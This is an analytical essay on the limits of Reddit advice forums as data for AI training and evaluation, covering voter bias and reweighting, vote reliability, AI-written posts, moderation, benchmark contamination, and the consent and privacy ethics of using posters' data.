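The large advice forums are in English, and their commenters tend to assume that the asker is American unless the post says otherwise, which affects their advice. If a worker asks whether an employer can dismiss somebody without giving a reason, "yes" is broadly right in nearly every American state but wrong in much of Europe. Advice about a hospital bill may depend on American insurance. A commenter who tells a 25-year-old to move out and stop answering a mother's calls assumes that young adults live apart from their parents, and that the parents won't need their children's income in old age. Commenters on r/relationship_advice make similar assumptions about money and housing when they readily recommend leaving a partner.

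Not all posts in English come from English-speaking countries. Jagfeld and colleagues, for example, placed 25 users elsewhere. Someone in Warsaw or Manila may describe a quarrel in good English and have it judged by American standards. Unless the post names the country, the dataset won't show the mismatch.

Researchers then narrow the material further. The MindSET team discarded posts in other languages, and Owen, Lynham and colleagues (2024) excluded articles in other languages from their review of the field, *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*. The review does describe one early study of a Norwegian forum, Doktoronline, in which psychiatrists followed the discussions in November 1999. People who wrote about sadness or resignation typically got constructive replies, and many went on to seek local support.

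That sounds much like a good thread on an English-language support forum, but the psychiatrists did not compare the two. Direct comparisons of advice across languages are scarce. A fairly simple study could collect verdicts on the same stories, in translation, from r/AmItheAsshole and its German counterpart, r/BinIchDasArschloch. The site and the voting system would be the same, so a difference in verdicts would be easier to attribute to the voters. The study would still compare only Germans and Americans who use Reddit.

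### Why more votes don't help

Suppose a man of 26 skips his grandmother's eightieth birthday for a concert he booked a year earlier. Half of all adults in his country are under 45. If 70% of them and 20% of older adults think he did nothing wrong, then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% of all adults think so, and a majority thinks he was wrong.

On the forum, younger adults cast 80% of the votes. The share that clears him there is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and his post is marked NTA. Extra votes only make the wrong answer look more precise:

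| Votes | Likely range of the share that clears him |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.9% to 60.1% |

The expected squared error of such an estimate has two parts:

error² = bias² + p(1 − p) / n

Here p is the forum's share (0.6), n is the number of votes and the bias is the gap between the forum and the country (0.15). Only the second part shrinks as n grows. With 100 votes the total is 0.0249, and with a million it is 0.0225, so 999,900 extra votes remove less than a tenth of the error. More than 99 times in 100, a survey of 100 randomly chosen adults would come closer to 45% than the forum does.

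If younger and older people agree about a story, it makes no difference who votes, and this is probably true of many threads about plain cruelty. In other quarrels, the result depends on who votes. The votes alone can't show which kind of story a thread contains, because strong agreement may mean that everybody would agree or only that the voters are alike.

### Reweighting, and what it can't repair

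Survey researchers have a standard way to correct for this, which is to weight each answer by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the concert example, a younger adult's vote would get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and an older adult's 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share that clears the man is 0.8 × 0.625 × 70% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 45%, which matches the share in the whole population.

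Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*, describe how Pew does this. Its contractor drew 18,800 addresses from the postal service's list and sent each a letter with two dollar bills visible through the envelope. Each response is first weighted to account for the person's chance of selection, which depends on the neighbourhood and the number of adults in the home. A procedure called raking then adjusts the weights repeatedly until the sample matches census figures for age, gender, education, race and several combinations of these. Only 29% of the sampled households responded, so even this survey relies on respondents being similar to non-respondents.

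A forum lacks most of what the procedure needs. Nobody chose the voters, so their chance of selection is unknown, and nobody knows which group each voter belongs to. A researcher could instead weight comments using guesses of each commenter's age and country, but a guess that is right 61% of the time would often give people the wrong weight.

Even perfect labels would not be enough, because older adults on Reddit may not think like other older adults. Suppose 50% of those on the forum would clear the man, compared with 20% of older adults generally. The raw result is then 66%, and reweighting by age lowers it to 60%, still far from the true 45%. Weighting corrects each age group's share of the sample, but not the differences between forum users and other people their age.

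Weighting also reduces precision, because a few people's votes count much more than others'. With the weights above, 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. Pew trims its most extreme weights for this reason. Weighting can't represent a group that has nobody on the forum.

### Representative of what?

Many researchers answer the objection that forum users are unrepresentative by saying they never meant to estimate a nation's opinions. For some purposes this is a good answer. For example, someone studying how r/AmItheAsshole assigns blame can use the community's own verdicts and doesn't need to sample anyone else.

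A researcher who wants realistic questions needs variety more than correct proportions. If women ask twice as many questions as men, that hardly matters as long as men's questions are included too. Forums can also reach people whom other methods miss. Jagfeld and colleagues compared Reddit users with the participants in 55 trials of psychological treatments for bipolar disorder, and in 89% of the trials the average participant was older than the average Reddit user. They warn against generalising from Reddit to everyone with the diagnosis, but they see Reddit data as a complement to trials, which also have selection problems.

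This defence is limited because forums don't contain questions from people who don't use them. Only 6% of Americans over 65 use Reddit, so a benchmark of forum questions may contain very little about widowhood, pensions or moving into a care home. A chatbot could score well on it and still give poor advice on these subjects.

The defence is weakest when developers train a reward model on the votes, because the voters' preferences then shape the answers everyone gets, including people who have never visited the site. The same goes for a depression classifier used on people unlike the users in its training data.

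A researcher who wants to know how common a problem or opinion is can survey a representative sample, and use forum posts to learn how people describe it. Pew Research Center (2025) used both methods to study parents. It analysed posts from r/Parenting, which had more than 8 million members, and separately surveyed American parents of children aged 12 or younger. The posts give parents' worries in their own words, and the survey gives a better idea of how many parents share them.

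## How reliable are the posts, the answers and the votes?

People who answer a post cannot check whether it is true. The woman with the electricity bill says the boyfriend stays five nights a week, but her friend might say three and add that he buys the food. Commenters can ask for more detail, but they usually hear only from the poster, so they judge her version of the story. A researcher can still use their verdict to test how a chatbot judges the same story, but not to establish who was at fault.

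Some stories are entirely made up. Commenters often accuse posters of inventing things, but there is no good estimate of how many stories on the large forums are fiction, and throwaway accounts give researchers little to check. Invented stories are most harmful to research that counts things, such as how often partners monitor each other's phones. They are probably most common among the popular stories, since people who invent stories want readers.

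Even an honest post may differ from the text that people answered, because posters can edit it afterwards. *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of r/AskDocs questions that rest on a misconception, excludes every question with an edit marker because, without timestamps, nobody can tell whether the physician replied to the old wording or the new one. If copies of a reposted story end up in both the training and test data, the model is tested on a story it has already seen. Researchers can easily delete exact copies, but they will miss reworded ones unless they also compare meanings.

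### Posts written by AI

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a post may also have been written by AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. Researchers have found much less AI-generated text on Reddit, though their data are older.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran the AI-text detector Fast-DetectGPT on nine million comments posted to 51 large subreddits between 2022 and 2024. The detector measures how predictable a text's words are to a language model. They flagged a comment only if the estimated probability of machine writing was at least 99%, and skipped comments shorter than 250 tokens. AI text was rare overall, but its share reached 6.3% on r/askscience and 7.7% on r/malefashionadvice in July 2023, and 8.5% on r/teenagers in February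 2023. They found very little on r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth.

Such a strict threshold misses a lot of AI text, so these figures look like minimums. However, La Cava and colleagues report high rates on r/teenagers throughout the period, which began almost a year before ChatGPT's release, so some of those flags were probably false alarms.

As with depression detectors, false alarms matter a lot when true cases are rare. The detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) wrongly flagged 1.70% of human-written Reddit texts in testing. If 3% of posts were machine-written and the detector caught 80% of them, then in 10,000 posts it would flag 240 of the 300 AI posts and 165 of the 9,700 human ones. People would have written about four in ten of the flagged posts.

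In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), Ibrahim and Zaki estimated the growth in AI-written posts from average detector scores, without labelling individual posts. They compared 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25, then subtracted the change in hobby communities such as r/knitting from the change in informational ones such as r/legaladvice and r/AskDocs, so that any constant bias in the detector cancelled out. To convert scores into shares, they had four language models write imitations of real posts. The share of AI-written posts rose by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby ones, depending on which model's imitations they used. In support communities, including r/relationship_advice, the extra rise was 3.0 to 4.8 points.

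The method cannot give the total. If the share in hobby communities rose by 5 points, for example, the share in informational communities rose by 7 to 8. Detection also gets harder as models improve. Of the four models, the newest, GLM-5.2, wrote the posts that were hardest to tell from human ones.

AI-written comments are even harder to detect. Ibrahim and Zaki's detector had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.66 on replies from three of the four models, where guessing scores 0.5. A second detector did better but still struggled with two of the models. So researchers are least sure whether people wrote the advice, which is the part of the thread developers most want to copy.

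A developer who deletes every post that an AI detector flags may remove human writing by some groups more often than by others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested an old OpenAI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts and found that it flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other posts. The gap is small, and a few of the posts may have been machine-written, but newer detectors could have similar biases.

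Volunteers do much of the work of keeping AI text out of forums. Gilbert (2026), who has moderated r/AskHistorians, calls the job grueling in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. Marketers have a growing motive to get past moderators because chatbots often cite Reddit. Reddit has started using AI against AI-written promotion, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) documents how some opponents of AI also try to spoil data that companies might collect for training.

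### Is the top answer right?

The best evidence comes from medicine. For *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), three dermatologists made their own diagnoses for 300 posts with photographs from r/SkinCareAddiction and r/DermatologyQuestions, and graded the highest-voted comment that offered a diagnosis. In 31% of the posts, that comment named a condition that none of the three had suggested.

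That is not quite an error rate, because the dermatologists all agreed on only 52.3% of the posts. The photographs were often poor and the histories short. The dermatologists could also see the Reddit comment while making their diagnosis, which may have biased some of them towards it. On five-point scales, they gave the comments an average of 3.28 for accuracy and 2.33 for how misleading or dangerous they were. In 89% of their assessments they recommended seeing a dermatologist, though they acknowledged that dermatologists have an interest in saying so. A benchmark that treated any one dermatologist's diagnosis as correct would contain many doubtful labels.

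Other medical questions depend less on a photograph. For *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (Cole, Watkins and Kleine, 2016), eight doctors and nine laypeople rated whole threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit and two British sites, giving each a total score from 5 (best) to 25 (worst). Of 78 complete assessments, 63 came to 15 or less and only three were above 20. But one doctor gave a 10 and another a 23 to a Reddit thread on whether a five-month-old baby was too young to be exposed to chickenpox. The study covered 25 threads that Cole and colleagues chose, so it shows that decent threads are common, but not how often the top comment is right.

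Comparable gradings of legal and financial answers from Reddit are hard to find. Some financial questions, such as when a tax return is due, have a right answer, but others, such as whether to buy a house this year, depend on future prices. *Credible, Not Always Correct*, a 2026 study of Reddit posts about AI-generated legal advice, gives indirect evidence of how carefully commenters check legal advice. In small legal forums, 65.9% of the reactions discussed the substance of the law, but the average post drew only 2.5 reactions. The most careful checking therefore happened in forums with too few participants for votes to be informative.

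Verified experts help, but they don't answer every post. On r/AskDocs, 35% of posts between January 2020 and May 2022 received at least one comment from a physician, according to *AskDoc* (2025). These comments came from 1,641 physicians. A dataset limited to physicians' answers therefore leaves out nearly two-thirds of the questions, and those that physicians choose to answer may be unusual.

A credential is not always the best sign of knowledge either. The legal scholar Deborah Rhode told Vice that, in countries where specialists without a law licence may give legal advice, they do better than lawyers as long as they stay within their field. Her claim gives some support to r/legaladvice's choice not to check who is a lawyer.

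### Do moderators agree?

Moderators remove some of the worst answers, so the quality of a dataset depends partly on their judgment. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, covering 4.3 million approvals and removals. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on it.

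Almost half of the disputes involved a bot. When a bot acted first, it removed the content 95% of the time, and people often put it back. When two human moderators disagreed, the one who overruled the other had 51 more days of experience on average.

The true rate of disagreement between moderators is probably higher, because a case that only one moderator reviewed counts as undisputed. The 24 subreddits had volunteered to publish their logs, and most were about politics or other contentious subjects. Moderators of r/AskDocs may agree more often about pseudoscience than moderators of r/conspiracy do about trolling.

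Reddit is now automating more of these decisions. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that Rules Hub, an optional tool already tested in more than 700 communities, uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a rule. Moderators choose whether it flags the post or removes it. The language models that Alipour and colleagues tested did worse on disputed cases than on undisputed ones, so automatic removal is riskiest in disputed cases.

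### What one early vote can do

Votes would be a better guide to quality if readers cast them independently. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) tested whether they do in *Social Influence Bias*, a randomised experiment on a news site where users vote on comments. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one upvote, one downvote or neither. Because the assignment was random, comment quality could not explain any later difference between the groups.

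The first person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. The advantage grew as more people voted, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. The downvote had no lasting effect because other users tended to correct it. The effect of the upvote also varied by topic, so 25% is a poor guide to what would happen on r/AskDocs. But the experiment shows that one early vote can leave two equally good comments with very different scores.

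On Reddit, the first voters are a small group. Among 2,162 players of *GuessTheKarma* (2018), an online game about Reddit votes, 63% said they voted on posts, but only 13% said they voted on the page that lists new posts.

A place at the top of the page can also be enough to give a less popular comment the higher score. Suppose 1,000 people read the top comment and 5% upvote it, while 200 scroll down to a better comment and 10% upvote that. The scores are 50 and 20, although readers of the second comment were twice as likely to upvote it. The Stanford dataset's rule for turning scores into training data removes the advantage of being posted first, but not the advantage of a lucky early vote or a place at the top of the page.

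Humour adds to the problem. A joke is quick to read and needs no expertise to enjoy, so it can collect upvotes before anyone has finished writing a careful answer.

People's votes also depend on what they think the community believes. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a survey of Reddit users, participants were likely to upvote 83% of the opinions they agreed with when they thought the community agreed too, but 65% when they thought it did not. Reddit votes are anonymous, so fear of being seen can't explain all of the difference. Reddit also removes nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), and outsiders cannot tell how many remain.

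### What a score can stand for

A score records approval from the people who saw a comment and chose to vote. *The Language of Approval* (2025) treats scores as a measure of that approval, not a guarantee of accuracy. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) notes that the moderators of r/AskHistorians are among those who doubt that upvotes reliably indicate quality.

A score can be a weak measure even of what people like. In GuessTheKarma, players saw pairs of images from one subreddit and picked the one they preferred. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reanalysed their choices and found that players preferred the image with more net votes only about 58% of the time. A poll of three people would be more informative, although most images had hundreds or thousands of votes. Large differences in score were a more reliable guide than small ones. Taste in pictures may vary more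 than opinions on advice do, so the figure might be higher for r/legaladvice.

Askers and voters can also disagree. On Stack Exchange, where askers can mark one answer as accepted, *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and its acceptance. Voters favoured an answer more strongly once the asker had accepted it, even though its text had not changed.

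A large gap in scores is fair evidence that a forum's readers preferred one comment to another, but not that the preferred comment's advice is correct.

### How a search engine inherits the votes

Reddit Answers, the site's own AI search, finds threads that match a question, picks comments from them and writes a single reply with quotations and links. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited it with questions based on posts from 20 advice and support communities, ten large and ten small, including r/legaladvice, r/AskDocs and r/relationship_advice. A language model condensed each of 500 posts per community into a short question. The team submitted all 10,000 questions three times in a row, which produced 30,000 answers, and downloaded the 337,690 threads behind them, with 14.68 million comments.

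Two runs of the same question returned exactly the same set of posts 41.8% of the time for large communities and 24.6% of the time for small ones. When the posts matched, the answers were nearly always the same, so most of the variation came from the search, not from the writing of the answers.

Goyal and colleagues then compared the comments that Reddit Answers used with others in the same threads:

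| | Comments used | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank by score within the thread (1 = highest) | 0.91 | 0.45 (comments not used) |
| Direct replies to the post | 92% | 53% (all comments) |
| Median time after the post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours (other comments) |
| Score of zero or below | 0.53% | 5.1% (all comments) |

Early, popular comments had a large advantage, so any luck that put them at the top may also have helped put them in the answer. The audit can't show that a high score caused the selection, since popular comments may answer the question better. The team also didn't measure how often the advice was right. They tried to check whether the quoted comments supported each claim, but their two methods disagreed too much to give a reliable rate.

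The rewriting also removed most first-person words, which warn readers that a claim is one person's experience. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments and 0.06% of the answers. Readers can discount "I stopped taking it and felt fine", but "Some people stop taking it and feel fine" sounds more like a finding.

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to mix non-toxic glue into the sauce. The advice matched a joke that a Reddit user had posted eleven years earlier. The joke was obvious in the thread, but the summary presented it as a cooking tip. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, acknowledged that some summaries had drawn on sarcastic forum posts and said Google had limited the use of such material where it could mislead.

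### What the archives leave out

In 2015 Jason Baumgartner, who created Pushshift, released a dataset that he advertised as containing every publicly available Reddit comment. Devin Gaffney and J. Nathan Matias (2018) showed in *Caveat Emptor, Computational Social Science* that it had substantial gaps. Reddit numbers its posts and comments in sequence, so missing numbers point to missing records. Some comments also replied to items that the dataset lacked.

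"Caveat Emptor, Computational Social Science" reports that missing Reddit data poses the strongest risk to research on users' histories and networks, a moderate risk to research on activity counts, and a lower risk to machine learning that makes no claim to represent Reddit. Histories are most affected because small gaps add up. If 1% of records were missing at random, a user with 100 posts would have a 63% chance of losing at least one. In a depression dataset, the lost post might be the one announcing the diagnosis, and the user could end up in the control group.

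Later archives also have gaps, partly because users delete posts and moderators remove comments. An archive that copies a comment within seconds keeps the text even if moderators later remove it, but records the score before it has had much time to change. An archive that copies comments a month later has settled scores but lacks the comments that had been deleted or removed by then. Developers would like both the settled scores and the removed comments, because a dangerous answer that the moderators of r/AskDocs took down is a good example of what a model should not write.

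### Questions the model has already seen

A forum post makes a poor test question if its thread was in the model's training data. The model may have memorized the verdict or the top comment, so a good score may reflect memory as well as judgment. Suppose a model judges unfamiliar stories correctly 70% of the time but has memorized the verdicts of 300 stories in a test of 1,000. It would score about 79% (300 + 0.7 × 700 = 790 correct).

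Kumar and colleagues, who tested chatbots on posts about self-discipline, think a model is unlikely to have memorised a particular thread exactly because Reddit is so large. That is reasonable for an obscure post, but famous stories reappear on other subreddits and in news articles, so a model's training data may include them many times. A chatbot that can search the web might also find the original thread during the test.

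The usual remedy is to use only new posts, as Zellers and colleagues did in 2020, because a current model may have trained on older ones. This works less well now because a chatbot may have written some of the new posts, whereas people almost certainly wrote those from before November 2022.

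## Did the people who posted consent, and can they be harmed?

Researchers have asked very few of the people in their datasets for consent. The 90 Reddit users who completed eRisk's depression questionnaire agreed to take part. The 20,406 diagnosed users in SMHD and the people whose quarrels make up Scruples did not, and most of them have probably never heard of the research. Everyone on Reddit accepts terms that let the company share what they write, but few people read them, and researchers disagree about whether accepting them counts as consent.

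### Reasons for not asking

The most common argument for not seeking consent is that the posts are public. *Patterns of Routes of Administration and Drug Tampering for Nonmedical Opioid Consumption* (2021), a study of how Reddit users misuse opioids, gives a typical version. The researchers concluded that they did not need consent because the subreddits required no password and had thousands of subscribers, they never contacted any users, and they thought it unlikely that anyone could discover a pseudonymous user's real identity. They added that users were "fully aware" that anyone could read their posts.

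Asking for consent would also be difficult. Jagfeld and colleagues, who profiled 19,685 people with a self-reported bipolar diagnosis, pointed out that researchers often can't get consent from thousands of users after the fact. When Reagle wrote to people who had posted on advice forums, Reddit let him send one message every 40 seconds, fast enough to reach all 19,685 in about nine days. But only about 7% replied, and fewer than 2% of the throwaway accounts did. At 7%, Jagfeld's team would have heard from about 1,400 people, who would probably have differed from those who stayed silent. More people might reply to a request for consent, since Reagle was asking for an interview, which takes more effort than giving permission.

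Researchers also argue that the work helps others. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) estimates that billions of people could benefit from better security advice, and acknowledges that posters may not know that researchers use what they write. The benefit is real, but most of it goes to people who did not take the risk of posting.

### Why ethics boards often have no say

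American universities that accept federal research money must have an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that vets research on people. Under federal rules, a study involves human subjects if the researcher interacts with living people, intervenes in their lives or obtains identifiable private information about them. A researcher who copies a public post has no contact with its writer, and most boards do not consider the post private. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of how people with ADHD manage their time, relies on this definition, as does *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of surveillance at work. Its researchers followed their board's standards when they interviewed workers but did not need its approval to analyse workers' Reddit posts.

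In his own study, Reagle collected data about deleted posts without ethics review, and applied to his review board only when he wanted to message the people who had deleted them. His consent form set a minimum age, and one of the first people to reply, a 17-year-old, declined because of it. But the board's rules would not have kept the same teenager's public posts out of a dataset.

The definition determines only whether a board has authority over a study, so a study outside it can still do harm. In *The ethics of publicly available data research*, Gliniecka observes that some researchers who receive an exemption go straight to collecting data, sometimes because they lack clear guidelines rather than from carelessness. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) reports that 86.1% of Reddit studies don't mention ethics review. Of those that do, 77.2%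 are described as exempt, and readers often can't tell whether a board or the researchers decided this. Only about 3% of all the studies mention a review without claiming an exemption.

Practice varies outside the United States too. The health ethics committee at Lancaster University in England reviewed and approved the bipolar study in 2019, although the researchers contacted nobody.

In *Remember the Human*, Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 134 papers that used Reddit data and discussed ethics. They found common concerns and precautions, but also questions that the papers had left unexamined. The review excluded papers that don't mention ethics, so it probably makes the field look more careful about ethics than it is.

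### Reasons for asking

People who post on a support forum are writing for its members. Adams (2024), in *'Scraping' Reddit posts for academic research?*, argues that many such forums present themselves as safe spaces, with moderators who keep order and other members who understand the context. A researcher who quotes a sentence outside its thread removes that protection. For example, a journal article might present a desperate remark as an example of suicidal language, without the kind replies it received.

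Adams also objects that people lose control of their posts once researchers copy them. In 2020 a team studying the pandemic released a dataset of posts by 826,961 people, drawn partly from r/SuicideWatch, r/addiction and r/schizophrenia. A person who regrets a post can delete it from Reddit but not from the copies that other researchers have downloaded. Adams therefore proposes treating deletion as a withdrawal of consent. Researchers justify copying a post by saying that it is public, and that justification no longer holds once the writer takes it down.

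The British Psychological Society's guidelines, which Reagle quotes, are more permissive. They suggest that researchers who otherwise handle public data ethically will probably not need to remove posts that users later delete, and should weigh the risk of harm against the scientific value. This is reasonable for an average over 800,000 people, which reveals nothing about any one of them, but much less convincing for a file that contains the posts themselves.

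Many posters were upset when they wrote. One of Reagle's interviewees said "I use Reddit to vent and speak out of frustration" and described worrying afterwards that somebody would recognise the story. Some posters are children. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,489 posts from two subreddits for teenagers, about romance, sex and emotional support from AI companions. They judged consent impracticable, paraphrased quotations, and published the posts' identification numbers without the text.

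In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to find posts whose writers were probably between 13 and 17, based on clues such as exams, teachers and parents. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of those it attributed to teenagers were by teenagers, and it found 74% of all the teenagers' posts. The team then extracted 17,053 word-for-word quotations from posts by 3,523 people, on subjects that included dependence and distress.

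Studies of children usually need a parent's permission, but that would be a poor solution here because asking for it could reveal a child's secret. To get a mother's approval to use her son's post about a secret relationship with a chatbot, a researcher would have to tell her about the post. Researchers must either use such posts without permission or leave them out, and leaving them out means knowing less about teenagers who have nobody else to tell.

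### What posters expect

In the best-known survey on this question, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes questioned 268 people with public Twitter accounts (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). About 62% had not known that researchers sometimes used tweets, and 43% thought researchers were not allowed to do so without asking. Of that 43%, 61% (about a quarter of all respondents) believed that using tweets without permission would break ethical rules, though ethics boards seldom require researchers to ask.

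The answers also depended on the research topic and on whether researchers used one tweet or a person's whole history, according to the University of Kentucky. Advice benchmarks usually need one post from each person, while depression detectors need hundreds, so the same user might accept one use and object to the other. Proferes called Twitter "a one-way mirror" and rejected the comparison to a public park, where people who notice an observer can walk away.

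The respondents were paid online workers, almost all of them American, and people behave differently on Reddit, where pseudonyms are normal. Reagle wrote in 2023 that nobody had done a similar survey of Reddit users. His 30 interviews with people who had deleted posts from advice forums are the closest substitute. Eleven said they had not known about particular archives that keep deleted posts, and six said they had. Of the 23 who said how they felt about it, 16 were unconcerned, four slightly concerned and three moderately so.

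The people who replied to Reagle were relaxed as long as nobody could connect the post with them. One said of posting from a throwaway account, "I feel like there's no way to tie it back to me." The sample also overrepresents unworried people, since those who badly want a post to disappear are unlikely to answer a stranger who has noticed that they deleted it. One of the first to reply asked whether Reagle was stalking people's histories. He asked about archives in general, so nobody told him how they would feel about a classifier that labelled them as depressed.

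### Posts that their writers take down

People's behaviour is better evidence than the interviews, because it includes people who would never answer a researcher. In August 2022, Reagle checked posts made from 1 March of that year:

| Where the posts appeared | Deleted by their writers |
|---|---|
| 15 technology subreddits | 20% |
| 14 subreddits on sensitive subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch and r/depression | 32% |
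| r/AmItheAsshole | 43% |
| r/Advice | 47% |
| r/relationship_advice | 54% |

Writers deleted advice posts more often than posts about mental illness, perhaps because the other people in a story about a quarrel might recognise it. The most common motive in the interviews was fear of exposure, which ten people gave and which included not wanting the post on their profile. Nine had got their answer or settled the problem, four had changed their minds or calmed down, and four had felt attacked or misunderstood. Deletion is therefore not always the request for privacy that Adams's proposal assumes, but a researcher can't tell from a deleted post why it was deleted.

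In a sample from August 2021, even among users with "throwaway" in their names, about a quarter had removed their posts within two days. Some people use such accounts more than once, so one post can lead a reader to others by the same person.

A deleted post may also survive on Reddit itself. A bot on r/AmItheAsshole copies each new post into a comment, so readers can still follow the discussion if the writer deletes the post. The copy doesn't include the writer's username. One interviewee was satisfied with this because nobody could click through to the profile. Another objected that "people should have the right to be forgotten".

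### Finding the writer of a quoted post

Researchers who quote a post usually leave out the username. This gives the poster little protection if a reader can find the original by pasting the quote into a search engine, because the original shows the username and often links to the person's other posts. If the woman with the electricity bill had posted from her main account, those other posts might reveal her town and her job.

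To test how well researchers disguise quotations, Reagle took 22 reports on Reddit research and searched for phrases of more than ten words using Google, Reddit and RedditSearch, an outside index. Three of the reports quoted word for word, and he found sources for all three, locating 38 of 41 phrases. The other 19 claimed to have reworded their quotations, but he found at least one source for 11 of them, and sources for about 53 of the 135 phrases overall.

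Some disguises failed for simple reasons. One team had added a single adjective to a twenty-word phrase, and another had changed little more than the punctuation. Some teams kept unusual words, which are easy to search for, or named the subreddit and the year. The disguises that worked came from teams that reworded heavily, tested the result themselves, or drew on a dozen or more subreddits.

A partial test can give false confidence. One researcher had changed words until Google no longer found the post, but Reagle located it through the outside index. "Oh no! I thought I had successfully disguised them," the researcher replied, adding that it was hard to reword a quotation without changing its meaning. This matters because readers can't check a paraphrase against the original words. Paraphrase may also protect posters less than it did in 2022, because search tools that match meaning, such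 as Reddit Answers, could find a post from a description that shares few of its words.

Reagle knew of no case in which a research report had led to a user being harmed. Such cases would be hard to learn about, since a person whose family had found a post would have little reason to tell the researcher. Users quoted in research can be identified, though, which is the first step toward such harm. A *New York Times* reporter identified and interviewed a person quoted in a study.

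### What a model can guess about a writer

Disguising quotations does not help if somebody can identify a person from an ordinary posting history. Even before language models, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had matched anonymous Twitter accounts to Flickr accounts by the pattern of users' connections. They identified about a third of the people who used both sites, with an error rate of 12%.

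Language models make it easy to guess personal details from text. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that the models could infer facts such as a Reddit user's location, age and income from comments that never stated them. A remark about a local tram line or a school tradition may be enough. No single comment seems revealing to its writer, but a model can combine hundreds of them.

Researchers now routinely infer personal details from people's posts for harmless purposes. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model to identify whether 109,581 people who had discussed AI in education were teachers or students, based on up to five posts or comments from each. The model gave one of those two labels to 82,373 of them. Two human annotators checked 200 users. The model agreed with one annotator 57% of the time and the other 63%, while the annotators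 agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The model was often wrong, though a model given a whole history would probably do better. Both correct and wrong inferences can harm people. If a stalker correctly infers somebody's town, that person is in danger, and if an employer wrongly infers that an applicant is ill, the applicant may lose a job without learning why.

### Being labelled as ill

Depression detectors are designed to guess at people's mental health from what they post. *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) sorts the ethical problems into three areas: the gap between what ethics committees oversee and what researchers do with social media, the validity of the data and models, and the consequences for the people involved. The problems it lists include wrong or unexplained predictions, bias, and use by unaccountable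 people.

Since few people are ill, most of those a detector flags may be healthy. A clinician who used it could talk to each of them and correct any mistakes. An insurer that bought the same predictions would have no reason to check, and the people flagged could not dispute a label they had never seen. The research team may intend only the clinical use, but it can't control who copies the method after publication.

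A correct label can also harm people. Those who announce a diagnosis to a small forum under a pseudonym have chosen whom to tell. A dataset that lists them as cases of bipolar disorder or schizophrenia reveals the diagnosis to a different audience, and the label remains after they have recovered or a doctor has revised the diagnosis.

### Harm to a whole community

A study can anger the people it describes even if it anonymises their posts. In June 2024, a British team published an analysis of posts on r/schizophrenia about receiving the diagnosis. The team had ethical approval and had anonymised the posts, but members complained on the subreddit and on X about the lack of consent and the risk of being identified, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*

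The subreddit required researchers to get the moderators' approval, but the team had not asked for it. Empty_Insight, a moderator, said that speaking even semi-anonymously was "no small feat" for somebody with schizophrenia and paranoia, which made the intrusion worse. The researchers apologised for the distress and retracted the paper.

Whether they should have retracted the study is debatable. Nobody had shown that the findings were wrong or that a reader had identified anyone. But the team had ignored a rule that the forum's members had chosen to rely on, and people who are already wary of posting may stop after such an incident. That would harm everyone who needs the forum, including people the study never quoted.

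American ethics rules are poorly suited to harms done to a community because they protect individuals. A researcher who publishes as zentavious gives the example of a University of Minnesota study in which researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system. The university's board exempted the study from human-subjects review because its target was a community, but the study badly damaged the volunteers' trust in the university.

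### How well the safeguards work

*r/ADHD* is a good example of current precautions. Its researchers collected no usernames and left out posts that writers had deleted or moderators had removed before the archive copied them. They paraphrased every excerpt, checked that search engines did not return the original, and confirmed that each original was still public when they wrote the paper. They stored the data on restricted systems and did not share it. They had GPT-5.4 annotate the posts through OpenAI's API, whose terms exclude such text from training by default.

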